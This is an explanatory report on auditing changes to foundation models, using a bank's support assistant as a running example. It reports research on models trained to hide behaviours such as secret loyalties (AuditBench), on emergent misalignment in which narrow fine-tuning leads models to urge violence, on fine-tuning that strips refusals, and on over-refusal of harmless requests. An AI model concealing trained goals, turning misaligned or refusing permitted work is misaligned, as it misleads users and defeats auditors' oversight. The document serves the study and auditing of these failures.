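# Auditing modifications to foundation models: fine-tuning, training data changes and system instructions

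## What counts as modifying a foundation model, and what an audit asks

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains once on a broad body of data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the name and gave as one example GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion adjustable numbers. Organisations rarely use such a model unchanged. A hospital may train it further on clinical notes, while a shop may only add a page of instructions before each customer's message. Either change produces a system that behaves differently from the one the developer tested, so the developer's test results may no longer hold. Auditing a modification means finding out what the change did, what went into it and who is responsible for the result.

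### The model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that could come next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer ends. Because of the draw, one question can get several different answers, so the thing to describe is a probability distribution over whole answers:

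p(y | x; θ, s)

In this notation x is the user's input and y is an answer. The letter s stands for the system prompt, which *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing such prompts, describes as instructions that a developer builds into an application before any user arrives. The letter θ stands for the parameters, or weights: the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

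p(y | x; θ, s) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Everything to the right of the bar, except θ, is the context. To turn the context into probabilities, the model passes each token through many layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for that token. These vectors are the activations. Unlike the parameters, they change with the input, and anyone who has the parameters can compute them for any input.

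The parameters come from training on a body of data D. The developer runs the model over the N tokens w of D and measures how poorly it predicts each one. The average is the training loss:

L(θ; D) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁; θ)

A token that the model gives a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token given one per cent adds about 4.6. Training then moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a θ that has already been trained and usually uses far less data.

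The dataset D alone does not determine θ. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that one dataset can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, because the outcome also depends on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings. An auditor therefore needs to examine the model even after reading every document in D.

### Which components modify the model

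A modifying component is anything that takes in a model with parameters θ and system prompt s and returns a model in which θ, s or both are different. The input is called the reference model and the output the modified model. Fine-tuning is a modifying component because it changes θ, whether it updates all the parameters or only trains a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to them. Rewriting the system prompt is also one because it changes s. According to the survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the weights requires access to the parameters, while changing the prompt requires only the ordinary interface for text input and output. Far more people are able to change the prompt than the weights.

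Changing the data affects a model less directly. If someone slips a thousand false documents into D, the deployed model stays the same until somebody trains on the altered set. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of changing a trained model and puts data changes in their own class because their effect depends entirely on the training that follows.

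The running example is a bank that wants an assistant for customer support. The bank downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the parameters θ for anyone to copy. It fine-tunes the model on several years of its own support transcripts, which gives new parameters θ′. Then it writes a system prompt s′ instructing the model to be polite, keep the conversation on banking and mention the bank's savings account where that seems relevant. So far the bank has used two modifying components, fine-tuning and a system prompt. It also connects the assistant to a store of policy documents, a tool that looks up balances, and a filter that blocks any answer containing a full card number.

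An output filter stops some answers from reaching the customer, but the model's distribution p(y | x; θ′, s′) is the same with the filter on or off. Afdideh and colleagues leave output filters out of their taxonomy for this reason, and add that the omission has no bearing on whether a regulator should care about them. A regulator probably should, because a customer whose answer is blocked doesn't care which part of the system blocked it. But an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning did has to turn the filter off first, or the test will measure the effects of both together.

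Retrieval is a borderline case. When a customer asks about overdraft fees, a search program finds the relevant policy page and pastes it into the context. This changes neither θ nor the written system prompt, so by the definition above retrieval is part of the system around the model and does not modify it. But the model processes a pasted page like any other context, and Afdideh and colleagues accordingly put prompting and retrieval under one mechanism, which they call context injection. If a badly configured document store returned the same page for every question, that page would function as a system prompt. Tool results, such as a balance the tool looks up, raise the same problem because they also enter the context. A workable convention is to count as s whatever the deployer fixes before the user's message, and to treat text that varies with the question as part of x. An auditor who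 applies this convention should still ask for the document store along with the prompt.

Activation steering is also hard to classify. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as altering the activations directly while the model runs, without changing the parameters. Strictly, it changes neither θ nor s. But adding one fixed vector to a layer's output at every token has the same effect as adding a constant term to that layer, which would change θ, so it seems more sensible to count this form of steering as a modification.

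### What an audit is and what it has to find out

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses a recent MIT Press book's definition of an AI audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that apply to an AI system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that a qualified party carries out the audit, based on evidence, to give others assurance. They also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system more broadly. For example, an auditor would verify whether the bank used the base model it says it used, and evaluate how often its assistant gives wrong advice about loans.

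Both definitions presuppose a yardstick. For a modified model the reference model often supplies one, and the first thing to ask is what changed in behaviour between the two. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, state exactly what this comes to for someone who can only send questions: a model is fully characterised by its distributions of responses, and two models differ if and only if some query gets a different distribution from each. In the notation above, a change in behaviour exists when there is at least one x for which

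p(y | x; θ′, s′) ≠ p(y | x; θ, s)

Two models can have different parameters and still behave identically, so a difference in weights does not prove a difference in answers. For example, reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the outputs. Nobody can test every input, so failing to find a query that separates two models shows only that the queries tried did not reveal a difference.

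An auditor also wants to know which base model, data and instructions the system was made from. The system's answers to customers are weak evidence of this. If the bank's assistant starts to push the savings account much harder than the system prompt would suggest, the cause could still be the prompt, or it could be sales talk in the old transcripts or a promotional page in the document store. Helm and colleagues used one method, based only on responses, on three tasks that resemble these possibilities: spotting sensitive fine-tuning data, covert persuasion through system prompts, and retrieval from restricted documents. The method can work because each of these leaves a trace in the responses. It also needs a collection of comparable models for which the auditor already knows the answer, and a regulator examining one bank may not have one.

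The bank itself could do better by testing the original and fine-tuned models, each with and without the prompt. If the sales talk appears in both fine-tuned versions and neither of the original ones, the transcripts are the likely source. If it appears only in the fine-tuned model with the prompt, neither the fine-tuning nor the prompt caused it alone.

The last question is who is responsible for the result. The answer depends partly on legal definitions of modification and partly on records of who chose the transcripts, who approved the prompt and who knew about the savings account. Querying the model won't reveal those facts.

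Diakopoulos argued in November 2026 that audits produce information which other people must understand, use and apply, and that this information does not guarantee accountability. If an audit finds that the bank's assistant misleads customers, nothing changes until a regulator, a court, a newspaper or the bank's own board acts on the finding. How much weight they can give it depends on the auditor's independence, methods and access. Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom the organisation hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, who are not hired by the organisation. Third-party auditors are the most independent but often start with the least access.

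### What an auditor can reach

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out a vocabulary for access:

- Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, for example the probabilities that the model assigned to each token.
- White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients (the directions in which a change of the numbers would raise or lower the loss), and allows the auditor to fine-tune the model.
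- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model's making and use: training data, code, documentation, deployment details, the developer's own test results.

Outputs, probabilities and weights provide increasing levels of access. Anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can generate outputs. Access to training data and documents is separate, because someone can have all the weights without knowing what D contained, as is common with open-weight models.

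Papers differ in what they mean by white-box and grey-box access. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and document stores of a deployed system but none of the model's internals, which is nearly the reverse of what Casper and colleagues mean by the term. Brundage and colleagues, unlike Casper and colleagues, count training data as part of white-box access. The label "grey-box" is therefore not very informative unless an audit report also lists what the auditor had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, partly address this problem by describing access to the model, information about it and time for the work separately. On time, they note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the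 UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, though less than their papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur hold that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, because it tests the system that people will use and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture. They grant that it cannot reveal intentions or working practices. Casper and colleagues stress that there are so many possible inputs that testers must guess where to look, and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. This is a serious concern for modified models, because someone who fine-tunes a behaviour into a model may also have chosen the input that triggers it.

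### Testing the auditors

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the method may be poor. To test audit methods, researchers build model organisms, which *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines as language models deliberately fine-tuned to show a specific behaviour. Because the researchers know which behaviour they trained in, they can check whether an auditor finds it.

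For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret loyalty to some country. They built the larger models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned some of these on 6,000 conversations, half of them demonstrations of the behaviour and half ordinary chat, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing a fictitious assistant that had the behaviour. Many of the resulting models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. During the audits, a system prompt identified each model as the fictitious assistant without naming the behaviour. The auditors were therefore examining new weights together with a new prompt, much like the combination in the bank's assistant.

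Researchers don't yet know whether success on a model organism carries over to a real modified model, and Wang and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They examined 80 small models that another team had released, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car. These models reached only 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of general conversation and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules by a different method, both scores improved significantly. One tool for reading activations improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. An audit tool's results may therefore depend partly on how the test models were trained. A bank that fine-tuned a model for a product would presumably notice if the training had damaged ordinary conversation, and would fix it.

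### Who can see what the bank did

The table compares three outsiders who might examine the bank's assistant: a customer, the financial regulator and the developer of the original model. It shows what each has to work with before any compelled or voluntary disclosure.

| | Bank | Customer | Regulator | Original developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights θ | yes | yes, by download | yes, by download | yes |
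| Original training data D | no | no | no | yes |
| Support transcripts | yes | own chats only | no | no |
| Fine-tuned weights θ′ | yes | no | no | no |
| System prompt s′ | yes | no | no | no |
| The assistant's answers | yes | yes | through test accounts | only as a customer |

The customer sees the assistant's answers but has no reference model to compare them with. Asking the assistant for its instructions is unreliable. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prompt that Microsoft's Azure service suggested to deployers, which has the model decline such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent". The regulator starts with much the same information, but if it learns which open-weight model the bank began with, it can download θ and put identical questions to both systems. It will then see the combined effect of the fine-tuning, prompt, document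 store and filter, and will need the bank's cooperation or a legal power to separate their effects.

Because the bank runs its copy of the open-weight model on its own machines, the original developer doesn't see the transcripts, the new weights or the prompt, and may not know that the bank is using the model at all. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a similar case in which the provider sees much more. A financial firm deploys another company's assistant, which begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The model's provider has the fullest view because it holds the weights and the fine-tuning data, while the firm sees only its own logs and prompts. If the bank had rented a hosted model instead, its own view would also have been incomplete. Neumann and colleagues describe how a provider can place its own system prompt above the deployer's, with each party usually seeing only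 the part it wrote.

Even a fully cooperative bank cannot hand over everything, because it never had D. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a company building on someone else's model would be fully credible only if an auditor had also examined the underlying model. Their scheme covers developers of the most capable closed-weight models but not companies that only deploy them, so it would not cover this bank. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. The bank can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon, and neither the regulator nor the developer would have any direct sign of the change.

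## Fine-tuning: what a change of weights does to behaviour

Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights slightly. The effect on the answers in the training data is easy to calculate, but the effect on the model's other answers is hard to predict, so an auditor has to measure it.

### One training step

In the bank's case, each training example consists of a customer's message x and the answer y that a member of staff gave. A training program takes a batch of examples and computes the same kind of loss as in the original training, but usually over the answer tokens only:

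L(θ) = −(1/|y|) Σₜ log p(yₜ | s, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Because the sum leaves out the customer's words, training pushes the model to write like the staff and not like the customers. The program then computes the gradient ∇L, which holds one number for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Finally, it moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

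θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Common optimisers also adjust each parameter's step using its recent gradients. For example, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used a learning rate of 0.00001 to fine-tune a model of about three billion parameters on medical advice, in 397 updates of 16 examples each.

Suppose a staff answer begins with "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 20%, "Certainly" 70% and "Unfortunately" 10%. The loss on this token is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token. The gradient of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus one for the correct token. That gives −0.8 for "Yes", +0.7 for "Certainly" and +0.1 for "Unfortunately". Subtracting half of each gradient from its score raises "Yes" to about 34%, lowers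 "Certainly" to about 56% and reduces the loss to 1.09.

Real training can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them, and the model uses the same weights for every other question. A training step that makes "Yes" more likely after a question about overdrafts may therefore also change the answers to questions about mortgages or medicine.

Fine-tuning methods differ in where the target comes from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers in the data, such as those in the bank's transcripts. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same question and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

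### LoRA

Updating every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the program has to store a gradient, and usually some running averages, for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A, which together have 131,072 entries, or 0.78% of the number in W. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the layer's output along only 16 directions. B normally starts at zero, so the modified model is identical to the reference model before the first training step.

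In practice, developers multiply BA by a fixed factor. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used rank 32 and a factor of 64/√32, about 11.3. A developer can share the trained adapter as a separate file, or add it to W and share only the sum. A recipient who has only the sum needs the original W to work out what changed.

A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal. Domingues and colleagues note that earlier researchers produced broadly harmful behaviour with single rank-1 adapters. For the matrix above, such an adapter would have 8,192 trained numbers.

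### New abilities or old ones

If so few numbers are enough, perhaps fine-tuning mostly brings out what the model could already do. Researchers call one version of this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training selects a format and style. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned this into something measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, given a model's weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score with access to the weights:

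C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once θ is available. Nobody can compute the minimum length exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The team tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some of these tasks. At two bytes per number, the rank-16 adapter above would take up more than 151 kilobytes for a single matrix.

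The same experiments also show that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach the best scores. A model fresh from pretraining typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes, while a post-trained model reached the same performance with much shorter ones. If an ability takes a gigabyte of instructions to bring out, the pretrained model has it only in a weak sense. Critics of the hypothesis had made the related point that on many tasks performance levels off only after a good deal of fine-tuning.

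Reinforcement fine-tuning allows a more direct test of whether training only makes existing solutions more likely. Researchers take problems with checkable answers and compute pass@k, the share that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the modified model should lead at k = 1 and the reference model should catch up as k grows. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found this pattern with a four-billion-parameter model on 120 competition problems in mathematics. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but at 256 attempts the reference model solved 61.6% and the modified model 61.4%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a reversal for a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

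Zhang, Lu and colleagues also let the reference model write the answers and substituted the modified model's token only where the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the reference model to begin with "Alright", the modified model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. They caution that one borrowed token can redirect everything after it, and that no finite number of attempts reveals every solution a model could produce.

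Part of an apparent gain can also come from how answers are presented. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) graded answers twice, once requiring the specified format and once ignoring it. A short training run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the lenient score changed much less. A separate model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained version solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, another 2,000 training steps raised the first model's lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, which looks like better reasoning.

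Evidence against the view would be a problem that the modified model can solve but the reference model cannot, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems among questions that require a chain of searches, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the reference model solved 77 of 100 questions. After reinforcement fine-tuning, the model solved 81, including five that the reference model had missed, and failed one that the reference model had solved. The paper concludes that training expanded what the model could do.

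These numbers seem too weak to show that the training created a new ability. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time. The same two models also differed on 100 mathematics problems that the training didn't cover, with three gained and three lost, so results on a few problems can change without any new ability. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems is more convincing. The supervised model solved only 73 of the search questions. Nine questions were solved only by the reinforcement-trained model and one only by the supervised model, so the training method mattered even when the training problems were the same.

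*KARL* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement fine-tuning, a search agent's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in sixteen. This is a large practical gain, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught the model anything new, because raising the chance of success on a problem from 2% to 20% would have the same effect. Fine-tuning can at least teach something new in principle. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for a very simple kind of network, that fine-tuning can learn a feature absent from pretraining while keeping the old ones.

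On balance, the evidence suggests that short fine-tuning usually adjusts existing abilities, though fine-tuning can add new ones when training is long or the task involves several dependent steps. So one failed attempt by the reference model is weak evidence that a fine-tuned version will also fail. A skill that fine-tuning seems to have removed may also still be there. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found, in small controlled settings, that fine-tuning changed existing capabilities only minimally and that further training could revive them. According to research summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), forcing new facts into a model during fine-tuning makes it generate more false statements. The bank would therefore probably do better to keep its current overdraft fees in the document store than to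 train them into the weights.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on examples of insecure code. The modified model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money or calling for the eradication of humanity. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for this effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly far outside that task. Other teams have since produced it by training models on bad advice in several fields, and even on data whose individual examples look harmless.

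A fine-tuned model's measured misalignment rate depends on the questions it is asked, so the rate means little without them. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir reported rates for three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained respectively on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Each model answered each of 168 questions from outside its training domain eight times. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment but at least 70 on coherence. The misalignment rates were 26.8% for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. On a different set of nine questions, the rates for the same models were 38.9%, 50.7% and 41.7%.

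Domingues and colleagues published a broader benchmark in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, which gave 104 adapters, and tested eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, among them deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. For each modified model they removed items from its training domain, because a model trained on bad medical advice will of course give more of it. They then expressed each change as a fraction of the room left for getting worse:

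Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate after. If a model deceives in 50% of cases before and 75% after, Δ is 0.5. The table gives the average Δ over all behaviours and datasets, as well as the average change in scores on three tests of general ability and in the share of answers that made sense.

| Model | Average shift Δ | General ability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
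|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Size doesn't explain the ranking. The two newest models shifted least, but for Qwen3.8-27B this may be due more to the training method than to the model. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, and the adapters didn't change the corresponding part of the other 48. Full fine-tuning might shift it more. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since a model that knows less also gives more wrong answers. The team trained each combination only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

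A short test missed shifts in behaviour that an auditor should note. On the eight questions that most researchers have used since 2025, the models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on average, as did those fine-tuned on one set of wrong mathematics. Yet the insecure-code models had shifted by 0.18 on discrimination, and the mathematics models by 0.31 on deception.

Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. One account is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text and that harmful examples strengthen a malicious one. Another is that new training partly overwrites the earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly increased as the loss on the training data fell, so one dataset can look more dangerous than another because the model learned more of it. None of the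 several learning-rate schedules they tried gave clearly better behaviour at the same loss.

### Why the comparison needs a harmless fine-tune

A model may behave worse after training on harmful data because the data was harmful, or because any training with those settings would have disturbed it. Comparing it only with the reference model cannot separate these causes. Researchers therefore train a second copy in the same way on matched harmless data, ideally the same questions with good answers instead of bad ones. The difference between the two fine-tuned models estimates the effect of the harmful content, and the difference between the harmless fine-tune and the reference model shows the effect of the training itself. Domingues and colleagues had such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and the controls hardly changed.

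In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and, as a control, on matched secure code. They then had the models answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, a measure of how consistently a model repeated its answers fell by 75% on average across four model families. The same measure fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the instability occurred with either kind of fine-tuning. Alignment scores separated the two conditions better. GPT-4.1 scored 93.3 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 93.6 after secure code and 41.9 after insecure code.

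Costa and Vicente excluded a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the main analysis because they concluded that it was broadly sensitive to fine-tuning. After either kind of training, it responded to most ordinary questions with code. Its coherence score fell from 96.0 to 28.1 with the harmless data and to 7.4 with the harmful data, and its consistency dropped by about 35% in both cases.

The exclusion is reasonable, but the same doubt applies to Qwen3, which they kept. Its coherence fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after fine-tuning on secure code, lower than the 51.2 it had after insecure code. Part of the reason may be that they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 with a learning rate twenty times the one Haseeb and Tahir used.

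Data that look harmless can also have harmful effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from a public forum, using the most upvoted answers in one version and the most downvoted in the other. Both versions caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Some data can even pass on a trait they have no visible connection to, an effect known as subliminal learning. An auditor therefore needs to compare a control with the reference model before relying on it.

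Suppose a regulator suspects that sales talk in the bank's transcripts has made the assistant less honest about other subjects. A proper control would be the original model fine-tuned with the same settings on the same customer questions, but with the sales talk edited out of the answers. To make one, the regulator would need the transcripts and the training settings, or the bank would have to run the training itself.

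### Loss of safety behaviour in publicly shared models

Fine-tuning can also remove safety behaviour in a simpler way, by making a model comply with harmful requests it used to refuse. This can happen unintentionally, because fine-tuning on benign data sometimes weakens refusals too. Most evidence comes from models that researchers trained themselves, but *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published.

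They picked their sample by hand from a filtered list rather than at random. They began with a census of text-generation models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Four popular base models had about 2,700 derivatives there, which a keyword filter reduced to about 1,300. A language model then scored how well each model's description documented its task, method, data and safety. The researchers read the highest-scoring descriptions and chose a varied set, including some models that their makers had deliberately made unsafe. They compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B on 15 public benchmarks.

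On average, the Llama group scored 4.9 points out of 100 worse on safety than its reference model, while the Qwen group scored 0.7 points better. One of the eight Llama models is the version from before instruction training, which never had the safety behaviour that the others could lose. It scored 17.5 points below the reference model, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Another model, which scored 14.2 points worse, accounts for most of the remaining loss.

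In the Qwen group, a coding model lost 13.5 points on safety and a model for calling software functions gained 18.5. That gain is less impressive because the same model became 29.7 points worse at accepting harmless requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything will look safe on a test of harmful requests. All four Qwen models became more likely to refuse harmless requests, by 20.1 points on average. Both groups also lost more than nine points of general ability, a larger and more consistent drop than the loss of safety.

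These figures cannot be used to estimate how often fine-tuned models in general become less safe, because the sample was limited to well-documented models and included deliberately unsafe ones. It also had no matched harmless fine-tunes for comparison, so the cause of any one model's decline remains unknown. However, some models fine-tuned from the same base became safer while others became less safe, and their published descriptions were a poor guide to which. The bank can therefore infer little about its own model from an average of other people's. It has to run the safety tests on its fine-tuned version, with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

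Someone can also remove safety behaviour on purpose, using the same procedure as any other fine-tuning. Earlier studies found that small datasets and inexpensive adapters can be enough. The developer of an open-weight model cannot prevent this once the weights are public. Hosted models are also exposed if the provider offers fine-tuning as a service. Costa and Vicente, for example, trained their insecure-code versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface.

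## Changes to training data and what the data can hide

Before fine-tuning, the bank's developers could remove support transcripts that contain sales talk, add new ones about fraud, rewrite clumsy answers, or have another language model generate synthetic conversations. An auditor who has both versions of the dataset can list every difference by comparing the files, but finding out how the model would have behaved if the data had been different is much harder.

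### The counterfactual and its price

Write A(D) for the parameters that a training procedure A produces from the data D. The effect of a set of documents S on the probability of an answer y is then

p(y | x; A(D), s) − p(y | x; A(D without S), s)

The direct way to measure this is to train again without S. The bank can afford that for its own fine-tuning, but almost nobody can for the original training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 300,000 times as much as fine-tuning it on 50 million tokens. Testing each new suspicion about the data would take another run. Training also involves random choices, such as document order, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different models, and one retrained model may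 not be enough.

Data attribution replaces retraining with an estimate. One training step on a document z moves the parameters by −η∇L_z, where L_z is the loss on that document. If the step is small, the loss L_q on some answer of interest changes by about

ΔL_q ≈ −η ∇L_q · ∇L_z

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Suppose q is a pitch for the savings account and a toy model has two parameters, with ∇L_q = (2, −1). A transcript with gradient (1, 0) gives a product of 2, so a step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss on the pitch by 0.02 and makes the pitch more likely. A transcript with gradient (1, 2) gives zero and has no effect. A document's score is the sum of these reductions in loss over every step that used it, and the auditor can read the highest-scoring documents first. Influence functions, a related method, estimate how the final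 parameters would shift if one document had counted for slightly less.

Both methods assume that the effects of small changes add up linearly, which can mislead. If the transcripts contain ten near-copies of one sales pitch, each may get a high score, yet removing any one would change little because the other nine remain. Attribution also requires the weights and the documents, so a regulator without the transcripts can't use it. The bank could sensibly use attribution to choose suspect transcripts, then retrain without them to confirm the result.

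### Removing material: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a counterfactual of this kind for its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

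The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, or 9.5 of 57.2 points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, Moonshot filtered both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, and tried to preserve general programming skill. That is probably why most of the gain survived, since finding flaws to exploit takes many of the same skills as finding flaws to fix.

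Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that the announcement was a launch post, not a technical report, and that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were released. Moonshot released them in November, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found it about as capable on these ranges as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest range.

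The same post calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Constantin reports that Moonshot's stated purpose was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had scored higher, with 85.7%. But on AISI's ranges, K3.1 Pro does seem to have pushed the limit despite the cuts.

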